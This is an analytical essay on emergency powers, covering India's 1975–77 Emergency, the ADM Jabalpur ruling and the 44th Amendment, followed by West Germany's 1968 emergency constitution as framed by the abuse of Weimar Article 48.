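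By then the police had arrested hundreds of Gandhi's opponents, including Morarji Desai and Jayaprakash Narayan, who led the protest movement against her. They used the Maintenance of Internal Security Act (MISA), an ordinary statute of 1971. Krishan Kant, a dissenting member of Gandhi's Congress party, argued in the upper house that this showed the government had already had all the powers it needed against a conspiracy. He was right that the arrests did not depend on the emergency, but the emergency took away the prisoners' legal remedies. On 27 June the president issued an order under Article 359 that stopped the courts from hearing claims based on equality before the law, on life and personal liberty, and on the protections due to people under arrest.

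The government also used older powers to censor the press. Its order of 26 June, issued under the Defence of India Rules of 1971, forbade newspapers to publish anything about the government's actions without written permission. Electricity to newspaper offices in Delhi was also cut off in the first days of the Emergency, according to *The Emergency in India* (2025), a factsheet from the Indian government's Press Information Bureau.

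Ministers argued that an internal disturbance threatened India's security. They cited student movements in Gujarat and Bihar, plans for a railway strike, the murder of the railway minister in January 1975, and Narayan's appeals to the police and army, which they described as incitement to disobey orders. The home minister told the upper house that 1974 had been more violent than earlier years. He said he had the figures with him but did not want to trouble members with them at that late hour.

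How the government made the decision counts heavily against this case. Officials responsible for internal security did not know that an emergency was coming. The Intelligence Bureau sent the home ministry a 34-page report on "the need for the proclamation" on 11 July, sixteen days after the president had declared the emergency. The Shah Commission, the next government's inquiry, concluded that Gandhi had planned the emergency to protect herself from the Allahabad judgment. The timing supports that finding, since she acted the day after she failed to get the judgment fully suspended.

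The declaration did not clearly break the constitution. There had been real unrest, and Article 352 required only that the president judge danger to be imminent. It also did not require the Cabinet to meet first, although Bhatt argues that bypassing the Cabinet violated the spirit of Article 74, under which ministers collectively advise the president. Conditions this loose could let a prime minister use an emergency to deal with a personal crisis, as long as there were also protests.

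### What parliament's approval was worth

The upper house, the Rajya Sabha, approved the proclamation on 22 July by 136 votes to 33 (Rajya Sabha, *Statutory Resolution Seeking Approval of the Proclamation of Emergency*, 1975). The elected lower house, the Lok Sabha, approved it on 23 July by 336 to 59, after more than fourteen hours of debate. The official record of that sitting, the Lok Sabha's *Statutory Resolution re* (1975), lists every member who voted.

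Some members could not vote because they were in prison. Krishan Kant told the Rajya Sabha that many colleagues were missing. Two of the prisoners he named, Chandra Shekhar and Ram Dhan, belonged to Congress itself, and Ram Dhan was secretary of its parliamentary party. Kant found it very hard to connect either of them with the right-wing conspiracy that the government said it was fighting.

The arrests did not decide the result, though. Approval needed only a simple majority, and two weeks later, on another motion, the Speaker announced that 336 votes were a majority of the Lok Sabha's total membership. The resolution would therefore have passed even if every absent member had voted against it. Congress had won a large majority in 1971, and the Communist Party of India, unlike most of the opposition, also supported the emergency.

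Imprisoning members may have done more to discourage dissent inside the ruling party. Any Congress member thinking of voting against the government knew that Chandra Shekhar and Ram Dhan had been imprisoned. At least one, Mohan Dharia, voted no anyway.

The government also asked both houses to suspend questions to ministers and all other business that ordinary members could start. On 20 July the chief censor told the press it could print the names and parties of members who spoke in the debate, but not their speeches. State radio and the newspapers then reported ministers' speeches fairly fully and gave only the names of the other speakers. In each house most opposition parties protested after the vote and walked out for the rest of the session. Tridib Chaudhuri, who read their statement in the Lok Sabha, said parliament was in no position to work as a free and democratic body.

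In the debate, Jagjivan Ram, the minister who moved the resolution, said the government had detained people instead of prosecuting them because their propaganda would continue during a prosecution. He was openly defending imprisonment as a way to stop people speaking. He also said that the opposition parties' behavior would determine when the proclamation would cease to matter.

Legislative confirmation failed as a safeguard because it required only a simple majority, which the prime minister controlled. After 23 July 1975 the government did not have to seek approval again, although the emergency lasted almost twenty more months.

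An election would normally have come before then. Voters had elected this Lok Sabha in 1971 for a five-year term, but Article 83 allowed parliament to extend that term by up to a year at a time during an emergency. Parliament did so in 1976, postponing the vote that was most likely to end the emergency.

### Three amendments

Parliament also amended the constitution, which requires two-thirds of the members voting in each house and a majority of each house's total membership. Each of the first two bills below was numbered one higher than the amendment it became.

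**The 38th Amendment** barred courts from hearing challenges to an emergency proclamation. It also confirmed that the president could issue a new proclamation while an earlier one was in force, because some petitioners had argued that the 1971 emergency made the 1975 proclamation invalid. The Lok Sabha took up the bill on 23 July, straight after the opposition had walked out, and passed it that afternoon by 342 votes to 1.

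Gokhale said that the amendment merely clarified the law. He had some basis for this, since judges had refused to second-guess the decision to declare an emergency in rulings from the colonial period onwards. But the amendment prevented judges hearing the pending petitions from taking a different view. It also changed Article 359. An order under that article had previously stopped people from going to court to enforce the rights it named. After the amendment, those rights did not bind the state while the order was in force.

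In the previous day's debate, also recorded as Lok Sabha's *Constitution (Thirty-ninth Amendment) Bill* (1975), a member had objected that the government was removing the limits on executive power "one by one". The walk-out made the final vote look more lopsided than opinion in the house, but opponents would not have blocked the bill by staying. They needed 172 votes to defeat the 342 in favour, and only 61 members had voted against the proclamation that morning, including two whose votes the clerks added afterwards.

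**The 39th Amendment** concerned Gandhi's own case, which the Supreme Court was due to hear on 11 August. Gokhale introduced the bill in the Lok Sabha at 11.04 a.m. on 7 August. Dharia complained that he had received it at 8.15 that day, too late to draft amendments. The Speaker had waived the usual two days' notice because the bill depended on an election law that the Rajya Sabha had passed the day before. The Lok Sabha's *Constitution (Fortieth Amendment) Bill* (1975) shows that the house passed it by 336 to nil before 1.50 p.m. The Rajya Sabha took it up the next day, and the president signed it on 10 August.

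The amendment took disputes over the election of the president, vice-president, prime minister and Speaker away from the courts and gave them to a body that parliament would create. Pending cases of this kind would lapse. The amendment also placed the election statutes on a list of laws that nobody could challenge for violating fundamental rights. Gokhale justified these changes by citing the dignity of the offices. One member who had voted to approve the emergency said that amending the constitution while a case was pending did not look "very healthy or good". He pointed out that even if Gandhi lost her appeal, she could legally stay on as prime minister for six months.

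The 42nd Amendment of 1976 was much broader. In 1973 the Supreme Court had held that parliament could not use an amendment to change the constitution's basic structure. The 42nd Amendment declared that parliament's power to amend had no limits and that no court could question any constitutional amendment on any ground. It also reduced the powers of the Supreme Court and the High Courts and lengthened the normal term of the Lok Sabha and the state assemblies from five years to six. According to a footnote in the Ministry of External Affairs edition of the constitution, the amendment's change to Article 352 took effect on 3 January 1977.

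The government used each new amendment to remove a possible check on the previous one. The 38th Amendment barred citizens from challenging the emergency in court, but they could still ask judges to strike down the amendment itself. The 42nd was meant to prevent that too. Sitting members of parliament also extended their own terms by a year.

### The scale of the harm

Most figures for the emergency come from the Shah Commission, which the new government set up on 28 May 1977 under J. C. Shah, a former chief justice of India. The Deccan Herald's *Over 1.07 cr sterilised during Emergency, exceeding target of 67.4 lakh* (2025) describes its task as investigating "excesses, malpractices and misdeeds". The commission held public hearings, took testimony and examined official files. Its surviving papers include a summary of events between 12 and 22 June 1975 and lists of witnesses, according to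 a catalogue from Ashoka University.

According to Republic World, the Commission counted about 111,000 people arrested or detained, an average of 176 a day. Of these, 31,737 were in Uttar Pradesh, Gandhi's home state. Nearly 35,000 of the total were held under MISA, and the other 76,000 or so were presumably held mainly under the Defence of India Rules.

Before the Commission existed, the new home minister, Charan Singh, had given parliament a similar figure of 34,630 people detained under MISA up to 19 March 1977 (Lok Sabha, *Written Answers*, 1977). For 28,386 of them, more than four in five, the authorities had made a declaration under section 16A, which allowed them to hold a person without giving reasons. These prisoners had nowhere to appeal after the Supreme Court ruled in *ADM Jabalpur* in 1976 that detainees could not seek habeas corpus.

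The government also used the emergency to push a sterilisation campaign unrelated to internal disturbance. Several states denied rations, housing, jobs, health care or loans to people with more than two or three children who would not be sterilised. The table uses the Commission's figures, as reported in NewsDrum's *Over 1.07 cr sterilised during Emergency, exceeding target of 67.4 lakh*.

| Year | Target | Operations | Operations as a share of target |
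|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–76 | 2,485,000 | 2,624,755 | 106% |
| 1976–77 | 4,255,500 | 8,132,209 | 191% |

The Commission recorded 1,774 deaths linked to sterilisation operations and 548 complaints that unmarried people had been sterilised. Its reports also covered slum demolitions, according to The South First's *Fifty years of Emergency*. Bhatt describes bulldozers demolishing homes whose occupants had no chance to object.

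The table counts all sterilisations, including voluntary ones, and its first row includes almost three months before the emergency because India's statistical year starts in April. The figures for deaths and complaints cover only reported cases. The Press Information Bureau gives 2.642 million operations for the first year, probably because someone swapped two digits. The Commission may also have been biased, since Gandhi's opponents appointed it and some of them had been her prisoners. But many of the figures are administrative counts from her own period in office, and she had little reason to exaggerate them. The Commission's conclusions about her motives are more open to challenge, though the timing of the proclamation and the late intelligence report support them.

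### Why Gandhi called an election

On 18 January 1977 Gandhi called a general election for March, although Article 352 did not require one and parliament could have extended its term again. She also began to free political prisoners. The Hans India's *Why did Indira Gandhi impose Emergency in 1975* says she released all of them, but Charan Singh's answer suggests that some section 16A detainees stayed in prison until the emergency ended.

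India voted between 16 and 20 March, and Congress lost. Gandhi and her son Sanjay were defeated in their constituencies, as was every Congress candidate in Bihar. Gandhi's outgoing government ended the emergency on 21 March, three days before the opposition's Janata Party formed a government.

The most common explanation for why Indira Gandhi called the 1977 election is that she expected to win. The Hans India says that she misread the growing resentment against her, and censorship would have made that mistake easier. Krishan Kant had warned the Rajya Sabha in July 1975 that a government that stifles the flow of information to the people also blocks the flow of information to itself.

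Others believe she wanted to restore her democratic reputation, at home or abroad. She had told a foreign journal that nobody could impose a dictatorship on India, and an election victory would have given the emergency a popular mandate. The timing also fits a more calculating motive. She called the election fifteen days after part of the 42nd Amendment came into force, so a victory would have given her a new parliament with a six-year term and courts with much less power. These explanations are compatible, and all assume she thought she would win. It is hard to say which mattered most without evidence of what she told her advisers.

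The 1977 election stopped the emergency, which parliament and the courts had not done, because Gandhi chose to hold it, let the opposition campaign and accepted the result. Krishna Iyer had written in 1974 that people who objected to an endless emergency should appeal to the polls. They had to wait until 1977 because the emergency had allowed parliament to postpone the vote.

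## Why did India's Supreme Court fail the detainees, and what was repaired afterwards?

On 28 April 1976 the Supreme Court ruled by four votes to one that nobody held under MISA could ask a court for release while the emergency lasted, even if the detention broke MISA itself. At least six High Courts had read the same constitution as allowing such challenges. The majority's reading was defensible, but the text did not require it.

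Parliament then rewrote the emergency clause through the 44th Amendment of 1978. Some of the changes would have made the 1975 emergency very hard to declare lawfully, but others, such as requiring a two-thirds vote, would not have stopped Gandhi's government.

### The order and the petitions

The president's order of 27 June 1975 suspended everyone's right to go to court to enforce Articles 14, 21 and 22. Article 21, which mattered most, forbids the state to take anyone's life or liberty "except according to procedure established by law".

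Earlier orders had been narrower. A 1962 order covered only people detained under the Defence of India legislation, and a November 1974 order covered only detentions under a single clause of MISA. In *Makhan Singh* (1963), the Supreme Court held that a prisoner could still argue, despite the 1962 order, that officials had broken the detention statute or acted in bad faith. The 1975 order was not limited to detentions under a particular law. The official report of the Supreme Court of India's *Additional District Magistrate, Jabalpur Vs. S. S. Shukla* (1976), usually called *ADM Jabalpur*, gives the full wording of all three orders.

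Prisoners petitioned the High Courts for habeas corpus anyway. The government replied that the courts had to dismiss the petitions without examining them. The High Courts of Allahabad, Delhi, Karnataka, Madhya Pradesh, and Punjab and Haryana disagreed, as did the Nagpur bench of the Bombay High Court. They broadly held that a judge could still check whether the right official had signed a detention order and had followed MISA. Some were also willing to look for bad faith. Justice H. R. Khanna, who dissented in the Supreme Court, counted nine High Courts on this side, but the summary at the head of the report of the case puts two of them, Madras and Andhra Pradesh, on the government's side.

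The government also fought the petitions in other ways. L. K. Advani, an opposition leader imprisoned in Bangalore, recalled that the attorney general, Niren De, flew in to oppose his case, produced fresh detention orders, and then argued that the petition against the old orders had lapsed. The lawyer Sanjoy Ghose recounts this in The Wire.

The law also changed while the cases were pending. An October 1975 ordinance made the grounds for most emergency detentions confidential. In January 1976, when the appeals were already before the Supreme Court, parliament turned this into an act and backdated it to June. Another new section declared that MISA detainees had no right to liberty under natural law or common law.

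### The government's argument

De's case had four steps:

- Article 21 is the "sole repository" of the right to life and liberty. No such right exists outside it.
- A prisoner who asks for habeas corpus is asking a court to enforce that right.
- The president has suspended everyone's right to ask for this.
- Courts must therefore reject every petition at the outset, even if the official who ordered the detention had no legal authority to do so.

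Khanna asked De what would happen if a policeman killed someone out of private enmity. Accounts of the reply differ slightly. In the historian Granville Austin's version, De answered that there would be no remedy while the emergency lasted, and added, "It shocks my conscience, it may shock yours". According to Krishna Iyer, De later told him that he had taken this extreme position hoping to shock the judges into ruling against him. Austin found speculation about such a motive credible. Others thought too much had been made of the exchange, and in Rajya Sabha's *Alleged twisting of remarks by Home Minister* (1977), a member protests that De had only answered hypothetical questions. Whatever De intended, his answer followed from his argument, because Article 21 protects life in the same words as liberty.

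### The four majority opinions

All four judges in the majority agreed that the presidential order barred the petitions, but they reached this result by different routes.

Chief Justice A. N. Ray accepted the government's premise in full. He wrote that any older right to liberty had become part of Article 21 and could not be enforced separately once the president had suspended enforcement of that article. He denied that this took any power from the courts, reasoning that they kept their jurisdiction while individuals lost their standing to invoke it. He answered the objection that officials might abuse their powers by pointing to a required review of each emergency detention every four months, but the review was done by the same government that held the prisoners.

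Justice M. H. Beg held that a detention order in proper form was enough to defeat a habeas corpus petition. He accepted that a detainee might sue for damages if an official had acted out of malice, and thought a court might free someone held by an officer with no power to detain anyone. He also praised the authorities' treatment of the prisoners as "almost maternal", in a passage quoted by the Vivekananda International Foundation, a think tank in New Delhi.

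Justice Y. V. Chandrachud thought the source of the right to liberty made no difference. Article 359 lets the president suspend enforcement of rights "conferred by" the constitution's chapter on fundamental rights. He read those words as identifying the right, so a presidential order naming Article 21 suspended every claim to personal liberty, whether it rested on the constitution, a statute or common law. He insisted that the presidential order did not permit officials to break the law, but he would have intervened only if the detention order itself showed a defect such as an improper motive.

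Justice P. N. Bhagwati agreed that an unlawful detention remained unlawful, and that the victim could sue once the emergency ended. He also accepted that people could enforce rights that ordinary statutes gave them, and that a murder prosecution could go ahead, although De's answer to Khanna had seemed to rule out such a prosecution. Section 8 of MISA, for example, gave prisoners the right to be told why they were being held. But it did not apply to anyone whose detention the authorities had declared necessary for dealing with the emergency. Most MISA detainees were in that group, so Bhagwati's concession on statutory rights was of little use to them.

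### Did the right to liberty exist only in Article 21?

The weakest part of the majority's case is the claim that Article 21 was the only source of the right. Well before the constitution came into force in 1950, Indian courts had required officials to show legal authority for a detention, following a 1931 Privy Council ruling in a Nigerian case, *Eshugbayi Eleko*. Bhagwati accepted this history, but he and Ray argued that Article 21 had absorbed the older rule, which no longer existed separately.

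Khanna replied that the drafters had written part of the right into the constitution to strengthen it. On the majority's view, Indians would have been safer in 1975 without Article 21, because the president could not have suspended it. He also pointed out that MISA, an act of parliament, set its own conditions for detention. A prisoner who complained that an official had ignored those conditions was relying on MISA, and Article 359 gave the president no power to suspend rights under a statute.

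The majority answered, reasonably, that suspending Article 21 would achieve nothing if a prisoner could still plead the older rule. But Khanna noted that the 1962 order had stopped people from challenging the detention law itself as a violation of fundamental rights, while leaving them free to complain that officials had broken that law. The 1975 order could have had the same limited effect.

Parliament's conduct also casts doubt on the premise that Article 21 was the only source of the right. If it had been, Parliament would not have needed a section abolishing rights under natural law and common law. Beg called that section unnecessary and attributed it to caution.

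This does not refute Chandrachud's opinion, which did not depend on the premise. His reading of "conferred by" is possible, but it treats words that appear to limit the president's power as if they imposed no limit. Khanna argued that when an order can be read in two ways, judges should avoid the reading that leaves people without any protection against unlawful imprisonment. That is the better approach to a clause that takes away a legal remedy, so Khanna's reading is stronger.

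Even if Khanna's view had prevailed, not every detainee would have been freed. Detainees could have challenged an order signed by the wrong official or a failure to follow MISA's procedures, but proving bad faith would have been much harder while the grounds for detention stayed secret.

### Why the majority ruled as it did

The constitutional text explains part of the outcome. The 1975 order was broader than earlier orders, and even Khanna agreed that some passages in *Makhan Singh* no longer applied. But the High Courts had the same text, so it cannot explain why the Supreme Court reversed them. According to the Vivekananda International Foundation, most independent observers had expected the Court to at least let judges check whether detentions complied with MISA.

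The opinions show clear deference to the executive. Ray relied on *Liversidge v Anderson*, a 1941 British decision in which the judges would not examine the home secretary's reasons for a wartime detention. He wrote that security considerations prevented the government from proving its evidence in court. Beg thought that deciding whom to restrain in an emergency was a matter of policy, outside the judges' sphere. Anand (2025), writing in the Hindustan Times, treats the case as a warning about combining legal formalism with deference to the executive.

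The judges also had reason to fear the government. In 1973 it had passed over the three most senior Supreme Court judges, Shelat, Grover and Hegde, after they ruled against it in the basic structure case. It made Ray, who had sided with the government, chief justice instead. According to *State of Judiciary During Emergency*, Jha's article for the advocacy group Common Cause, the government moved High Court judges it saw as independent to distant courts during the emergency. Jha adds that the Shah Commission later thought individual judges might have acted under pressure or out of fear.

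It is hard to tell how much this affected the votes. High Court judges faced the threat of transfer, and many ruled for the prisoners anyway. Khanna knew what had happened in 1973 and still dissented. But The Federal reports that Bhagwati and Chandrachud later admitted they had been wrong and apologised for being "cowards". If so, fear played a part for at least two of the four. Their statements are imperfect evidence of what they thought in 1976, though, because they made them long afterwards, when almost everyone condemned the judgment. Deference is the better-documented cause, and pressure probably made it easier for the judges to defer.

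### Khanna, and the overruling of the case

Khanna was next in line to become chief justice, but the government appointed Beg instead, and Khanna resigned. This cannot have influenced the earlier ruling, but it confirmed that a judge who voted against the government could be denied promotion. From 1993, Supreme Court rulings gave senior judges, rather than ministers, the main say over judicial appointments. Jha describes this arrangement, known as the collegium, as a direct lesson of the emergency.

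The Court also abandoned the majority's narrow view of Article 21. In 1976 a "procedure established by law" had meant whatever procedure a valid statute laid down. Two years later, in *Maneka Gandhi v Union of India*, a dispute over a journalist's passport, the Court held that the procedure must not be arbitrary, unfair or unreasonable.

*ADM Jabalpur* itself stood until 2017, when the Court overruled it in *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy v Union of India*, the case on the right to privacy. Mehrotra (2018), in *Habeas Corpus Case and Its Culmination*, treats the two decisions as the beginning and end of one story. He is a former judge of the Allahabad High Court, which had ruled for the detainees before the Supreme Court reversed it.

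By then the overruling could have little effect on emergency detention, because parliament had already stopped presidents from suspending Article 21. It may still matter for other rights, such as equality before the law. A president can suspend the enforcement of that right, and a government could have used the "sole repository" argument to claim that no older or statutory form of it survived.

### The 44th Amendment, clause by clause

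The Janata government introduced its constitutional amendment in May 1978. The law minister, Shanti Bhushan, had been the opposing lawyer when Gandhi asked Krishna Iyer to suspend the Allahabad judgment. In his statement of reasons, printed with *The Constitution (Forty-fourth Amendment)* (1978), he warned that a "transient majority" could take away fundamental rights, including life and liberty. The amendment's emergency provisions came into force on 20 June 1979. The table summarises them, mainly from the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs.

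| Change | Failure it answers |
|---|---|
| "Armed rebellion" replaces "internal disturbance" as a trigger | The government declared an emergency over protests, strikes and unrest |
| President needs the Cabinet's decision in writing | President signed before the Cabinet had met |
| Both houses must approve within one month, by two-thirds of those voting and a majority of all members | A simple majority within two months was enough |
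| Same majority must renew the emergency every six months | Parliament never had to vote again after July 1975 |
| Lok Sabha can end the emergency by simple majority; one-tenth of its members can force a sitting on this within 14 days | Only the president could revoke it, and ordinary members could not start business |
| President cannot suspend enforcement of Article 20 (protections in criminal cases) or Article 21 | *ADM Jabalpur* |
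| Freedoms of speech, assembly and movement lapse automatically only in war or external aggression, and only for laws that declare a link to the emergency | Any proclamation removed these limits on the state |
| Bar on judicial review of proclamations deleted | The 38th Amendment had closed the courts to challenges |
| Press may report parliamentary proceedings without censorship | The censor banned reports of members' speeches |

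The new requirement of armed rebellion would have been the most serious obstacle in 1975, because none of the events the government cited was one. The government would have had to argue that an armed rebellion was imminent, perhaps by pointing to Narayan's appeals to the police and army. The president still only has to be "satisfied" that the danger exists, but with the bar on judicial review gone, the government might have had to defend that claim in court.

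A requirement for written Cabinet advice would probably have delayed the emergency by only hours, since the Cabinet approved it as soon as Gandhi asked. But she would have had to tell her ministers before the arrests began, which would have given any doubters a chance to object or warn others.

The voting rules would not have prevented the initial approval. The government won 85% of the votes cast in the Lok Sabha and 80% in the Rajya Sabha, and in each house its votes were also a majority of all members. Renewal would have required further votes by January 1976, July 1976 and January 1977. Gandhi's party would very likely have won at least the first two, since it had the majorities to amend the constitution in 1976.

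The 59 members who voted against the emergency, out of roughly 520 in the Lok Sabha, would have been just enough to demand a special sitting. They could have forced more debates, which the press would have been free to report, but the government would have won the votes.

Protecting Article 21 directly addresses the ruling in *ADM Jabalpur*, because a prisoner can now ask a court to enforce the right to liberty during any emergency. This protection and the new trigger for declaring an emergency are the changes most likely to have altered events in 1975–77, but both depend on judges being willing to enforce them.

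The amendment also left gaps. It cut the Lok Sabha's term from six years back to five but kept parliament's power to extend that term during an emergency. A government could therefore still postpone an election like the one that finally ended Gandhi's emergency. Bhushan's bill would have required a referendum before parliament could amend the constitution to restrict fundamental rights or compromise the independence of the courts, but the act as passed has no such rule. A party with two-thirds of the votes in both houses can approve an emergency and also amend the safeguards against it, unless the courts find that the amendment damages the constitution's basic structure.

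### Has anyone tested the repair?

No government has declared an emergency under Article 352 since 1977, so the new safeguards have never been tested in one. The political theorist Rahul Sagar has warned that they may be weaker than they look. Gandhi's majorities in 1975 are a reason to share his concern, as are events in Punjab, where the government faced a violent separatist movement in the 1980s.

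The 44th Amendment had also tightened Article 356, which lets the central government take over a state, by limiting takeovers to one year normally and three years at most. The limit did not hold in Punjab, which the government took over in May 1987. Parliament had a large enough majority to amend the constitution, and did so three times in 1990 and 1991 to extend the takeover, eventually raising the limit for Punjab to five years. In 1988 it had also added Article 359A, which restored "internal disturbance" as a ground for an emergency in that state, but it repealed the article in January 1990 before any government had used it.

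Critics worry more about governments that never declare an emergency. India's constitution allows preventive detention in ordinary times, and the 44th Amendment tried to restrict this as well. Section 3 would have banned detention for more than two months unless an advisory board found sufficient cause. A serving High Court judge would have chaired each board, and the chief justice of that court would have recommended its members. But the act let the government choose when each section took effect. Casemine's *Constitution (44th Amendment) Act, 1978* (1978) gives a starting date for every section that changes the constitution except section 3.

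Habeas corpus also gives detainees little protection if courts are slow to hear their petitions. In August 2019 the Delhi High Court put off the case of Shah Faesal, a detained Kashmiri politician, until 3 September, although the government had not given its reasons for holding him. The Quint called the delay a denial of justice. LiveLaw's *The Habeas Corpus Conundrum* argues more generally that the remedy has grown weaker in the Supreme Court. These are commentators' judgments on particular cases and do not measure how often courts fail detainees. But they describe a way to bypass the limits on emergency powers, because a government can use ordinary detention laws without an armed rebellion, a two-thirds vote or renewal by parliament.

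Writers marking the emergency's fiftieth anniversary in 2025 agreed that *ADM Jabalpur* had been a disaster, and several were fairly confident that the damage had been repaired. Jha saw both failure and redemption in the courts' record. Bhatt thought that constitutional resilience had restored accountability, though he called fundamental rights fragile. The Vivekananda International Foundation concluded that the 44th Amendment had righted "a grievous wrong". That is true of the president's power to suspend Article 21, but much less true of detention without trial, which Indian governments can still use without declaring an emergency.

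## What does Germany's 1968 emergency constitution provide, and what does its non-use show?

India repaired its emergency clause after a government had abused it, while West Germany wrote its own in 1968 with the abuse of Article 48 of the 1919 Weimar constitution in mind. No German government has ever declared the state of defence, the regime for an armed attack. This is weak evidence that the careful drafting worked, because nobody has attacked Germany since 1968 and its governments have met the crises they did face with ordinary statutes.

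### The warning of Article 48

Article 48 of the Weimar constitution let the president take "the measures necessary" to restore public safety when it was seriously disturbed or endangered. He could send in the army and suspend seven rights, including personal liberty, free speech and free assembly. The Reichstag, the elected parliament, was supposed to pass a law settling the details but never did. Jakab notes in *German Constitutional Law and Doctrine on State of Emergency* that the constitution required no formal declaration of an emergency, and so had no rule for ending one.

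The article did contain one strong safeguard. The president had to report his measures to the Reichstag, which could require him to withdraw them, a power the French parliament did not have in 1961. But another article let him dissolve the Reichstag.

In July 1930 Chancellor Heinrich Brüning could not get his budget measures through the Reichstag, so President Paul von Hindenburg put them into force by decree under Article 48 of the Weimar constitution. When the Reichstag demanded their withdrawal, Hindenburg dissolved it and issued a revised version. At the election in September the Nazi party rose from 12 seats to 107. The Social Democrats, fearing the result of another election, then mostly let the decrees stand. In 1932 the Reichstag passed five laws, while Hindenburg issued some sixty emergency decrees. Starski, a German legal scholar who surveyed the country's emergency law in about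 2018, writes that Article 48 was used more than 250 times between the wars.

In July 1932 the national government used the article to remove the Social Democrat-led government of Prussia, the largest state. Jakab notes that the Reichstag had already been dissolved, so it could not object. The constitutional court did not restore the Prussian cabinet, in his view partly because the emergency provisions were so vague.

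The Reichstag building burned on 27 February 1933, four weeks after Adolf Hitler became chancellor. The next day Hindenburg signed a decree under Article 48 that suspended all seven rights "until further notice". The police used it to arrest thousands of communists and other opponents. The Reichstag's power to cancel emergency measures was of little use because the president could dissolve parliament. Hindenburg had done so on 1 February, so again no sitting parliament could demand that he withdraw the decree, and it stayed in force until 1945.

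### Emergency powers in foreign hands

The Basic Law of 1949 deliberately left out a general power to rule by decree. The United States, Britain and France still held emergency powers in West Germany. Their occupation statute of May 1949 reserved the right to take back full authority if security or the democratic order required it. A treaty that took effect in 1955 dropped this general right. The three powers kept the rights they needed to protect their troops in Germany until German law gave German authorities similar powers, including the ability to deal with a serious disturbance of public order.

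Hillgruber (2021), in *Die Notstandsverfassung von 1968*, describes how West German officials exploited this arrangement. The domestic intelligence agency had no legal power of its own to open letters or tap telephones. From 1956 it asked the Allies to do so under their reserved rights and hand over the results, even in cases that had nothing to do with Allied security. This bypassed German parliamentary and judicial control. The practice came to light in 1963.

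Successive interior ministers tried to replace the Allied rights with German law. Gerhard Schröder's 1960 draft applied the same rules to every kind of danger. Once the Bundestag had declared an emergency, the government would have been able to issue decrees with the force of law and restrict five rights, including free expression and association. Schröder called the emergency "the hour of the executive". All the parliamentary groups rejected his draft, mainly because it sidelined parliament.

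Hermann Höcherl's draft of 1962 distinguished between external danger, internal danger and disaster, and created a small emergency parliament of twenty members from the Bundestag and ten from the Bundesrat. The Bundestag's legal committee spent 38 meetings and more than 150 hours on the text. By 1965 it had cut back the restrictions on rights and strengthened the emergency parliament, now called the Joint Committee, so that government decrees would hardly ever be necessary. The bill still failed, because amending the Basic Law required two-thirds of each chamber and the Social Democrats (SPD) withheld their votes with an election approaching.

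In December 1966 the SPD joined the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) in a grand coalition. The only opposition party, the liberal FDP, had about 50 seats, so the government could now amend the constitution if its own members agreed.

### The dispute of 1968

Many people outside parliament saw the plan as a return to dictatorship. The critics included trade unions, churches and universities (German History in Documents and Images, *Bonn Demonstration against the Emergency Laws*, 1968). About 50,000 students and trade unionists marched on Bonn on 11 May (Press, *Bonn Bill Gives Wide Powers*, 1968). Protesters called the bills "NS laws", a play on *Notstand* (emergency) and National Socialism. Some compared them to the Enabling Act of March 1933, which had let Hitler's cabinet legislate without parliament. The comparison gained force because Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger had worked in Nazi propaganda.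 At a rally on 28 May, the writer Hans Magnus Enzensberger drew parallels with the failed revolution of 1848 (Enzensberger, in *Protest against the State of Emergency Constitution*, 1968).

Fritz Bauer, the attorney general of Hesse, who had brought Auschwitz guards to trial, made a more detailed case. Wojak, in *Imminent danger!*, reprints his foreword to a book by the political scientist Jürgen Seifert. Bauer argued that:

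- No coup threatened. The state already had intelligence offices, a strict penal code and courts that could ban hostile parties.
- The Basic Law had lasted fourteen years without an emergency clause.
- The draft was so elastic that it hardly differed from having no rules at all.
- A written clause would not stop officials from claiming unwritten powers too. The jurist Carl Schmitt had argued under Weimar that the state could act outside even Article 48 to save itself.

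Bauer also had evidence of what officials might do. An employee of the interior ministry had secretly photographed draft decrees, one of which allowed the police to hold people strongly suspected of planning political crimes. But Bauer's reference to fourteen years dates his argument to about 1963, and he discussed the types of emergency in the 1962 draft. Some of his complaints about vagueness and lost rights no longer applied to the 1968 bill.

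Carl Otto Lenz, a CDU member, presented that bill to the Bundestag for its judiciary committee. In his speech (Lenz (1968), in *In Support of the Emergency Laws*), he said that if it failed, people would still take precautions in a crisis, but without a legal foundation. He warned that a chancellor might claim whatever powers the oath of office seemed to require, or the Allies might step in. To rebut the charge of haste, he cited the public hearings, which had lasted 45 hours and included 42 statements. He insisted that the bill did not affect freedom of opinion, the press, assembly or association.

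Lenz had the stronger argument about whether to have a clause. The leaked decrees and the wiretapping showed that, without open rules, officials prepared secret ones or used someone else's. Bauer's warning about unwritten powers was harder to answer. Starski reports that neither courts nor scholars have accepted a later theory that emergency powers extend beyond the constitution's text, but in 1977 officials acted on something close to it.

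The Bundestag passed the amendment on 30 May 1968 by 384 votes to 100 with one abstention, according to the photo agency picture alliance. Fifty-three Social Democrats and the FDP voted against it, according to a summary by the school publisher Klett. The rules took effect on 28 June, when the Allied rights lapsed.

Ulrich K. Preuß, a constitutional lawyer who had protested as a student, later called the result "relatively harmless" and gave the protests part of the credit. The sequence of drafts only partly supports him, because the biggest change, from government by decree to an emergency parliament, came between 1960 and 1965, before the mass demonstrations. The need for SPD votes was probably the main reason for that change. But the trade unions, which had influence in the SPD, had opposed the plans for years. Within the party's parliamentary group, rebels who at first numbered more than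 a hundred proposed further changes, according to Humanistische Union's *Die Große Koalition setzt die Notstandsverfassung durch*.

### Four regimes instead of one

Article 48 gave the president the same powers against a riot as against a civil war. The Basic Law has separate regimes, which grant broader powers for graver dangers. The table draws on Starski and on the articles Jakab quotes. A *Land* is a federal state.

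| Regime | Trigger | Who decides | Main powers | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster (Article 35) | Natural disaster or grave accident | The Land; the federal government if several Länder are in danger | Other Länder's police, the federal police and the army may help | Bundesrat, if the federal government stepped in |
| Internal unrest (Articles 91 and 87a) | Imminent danger to the existence or democratic order of the federation or a Land | The Land; the federal government if the Land cannot or will not act | Federal command of the police; in the last resort, soldiers against organised armed insurgents | Bundesrat for police; either chamber for soldiers |
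| State of tension (Article 80a) | Undefined; most scholars require a probable armed attack | Bundestag, by two-thirds of votes cast | Laws written in advance take effect; the army may protect civilian property | Bundestag, by simple majority |
| State of defence (Article 115a) | Armed attack on federal territory, or the imminent threat of one | Bundestag and Bundesrat | Wider federal lawmaking; federal orders to the Länder | Bundestag with the Bundesrat's consent |

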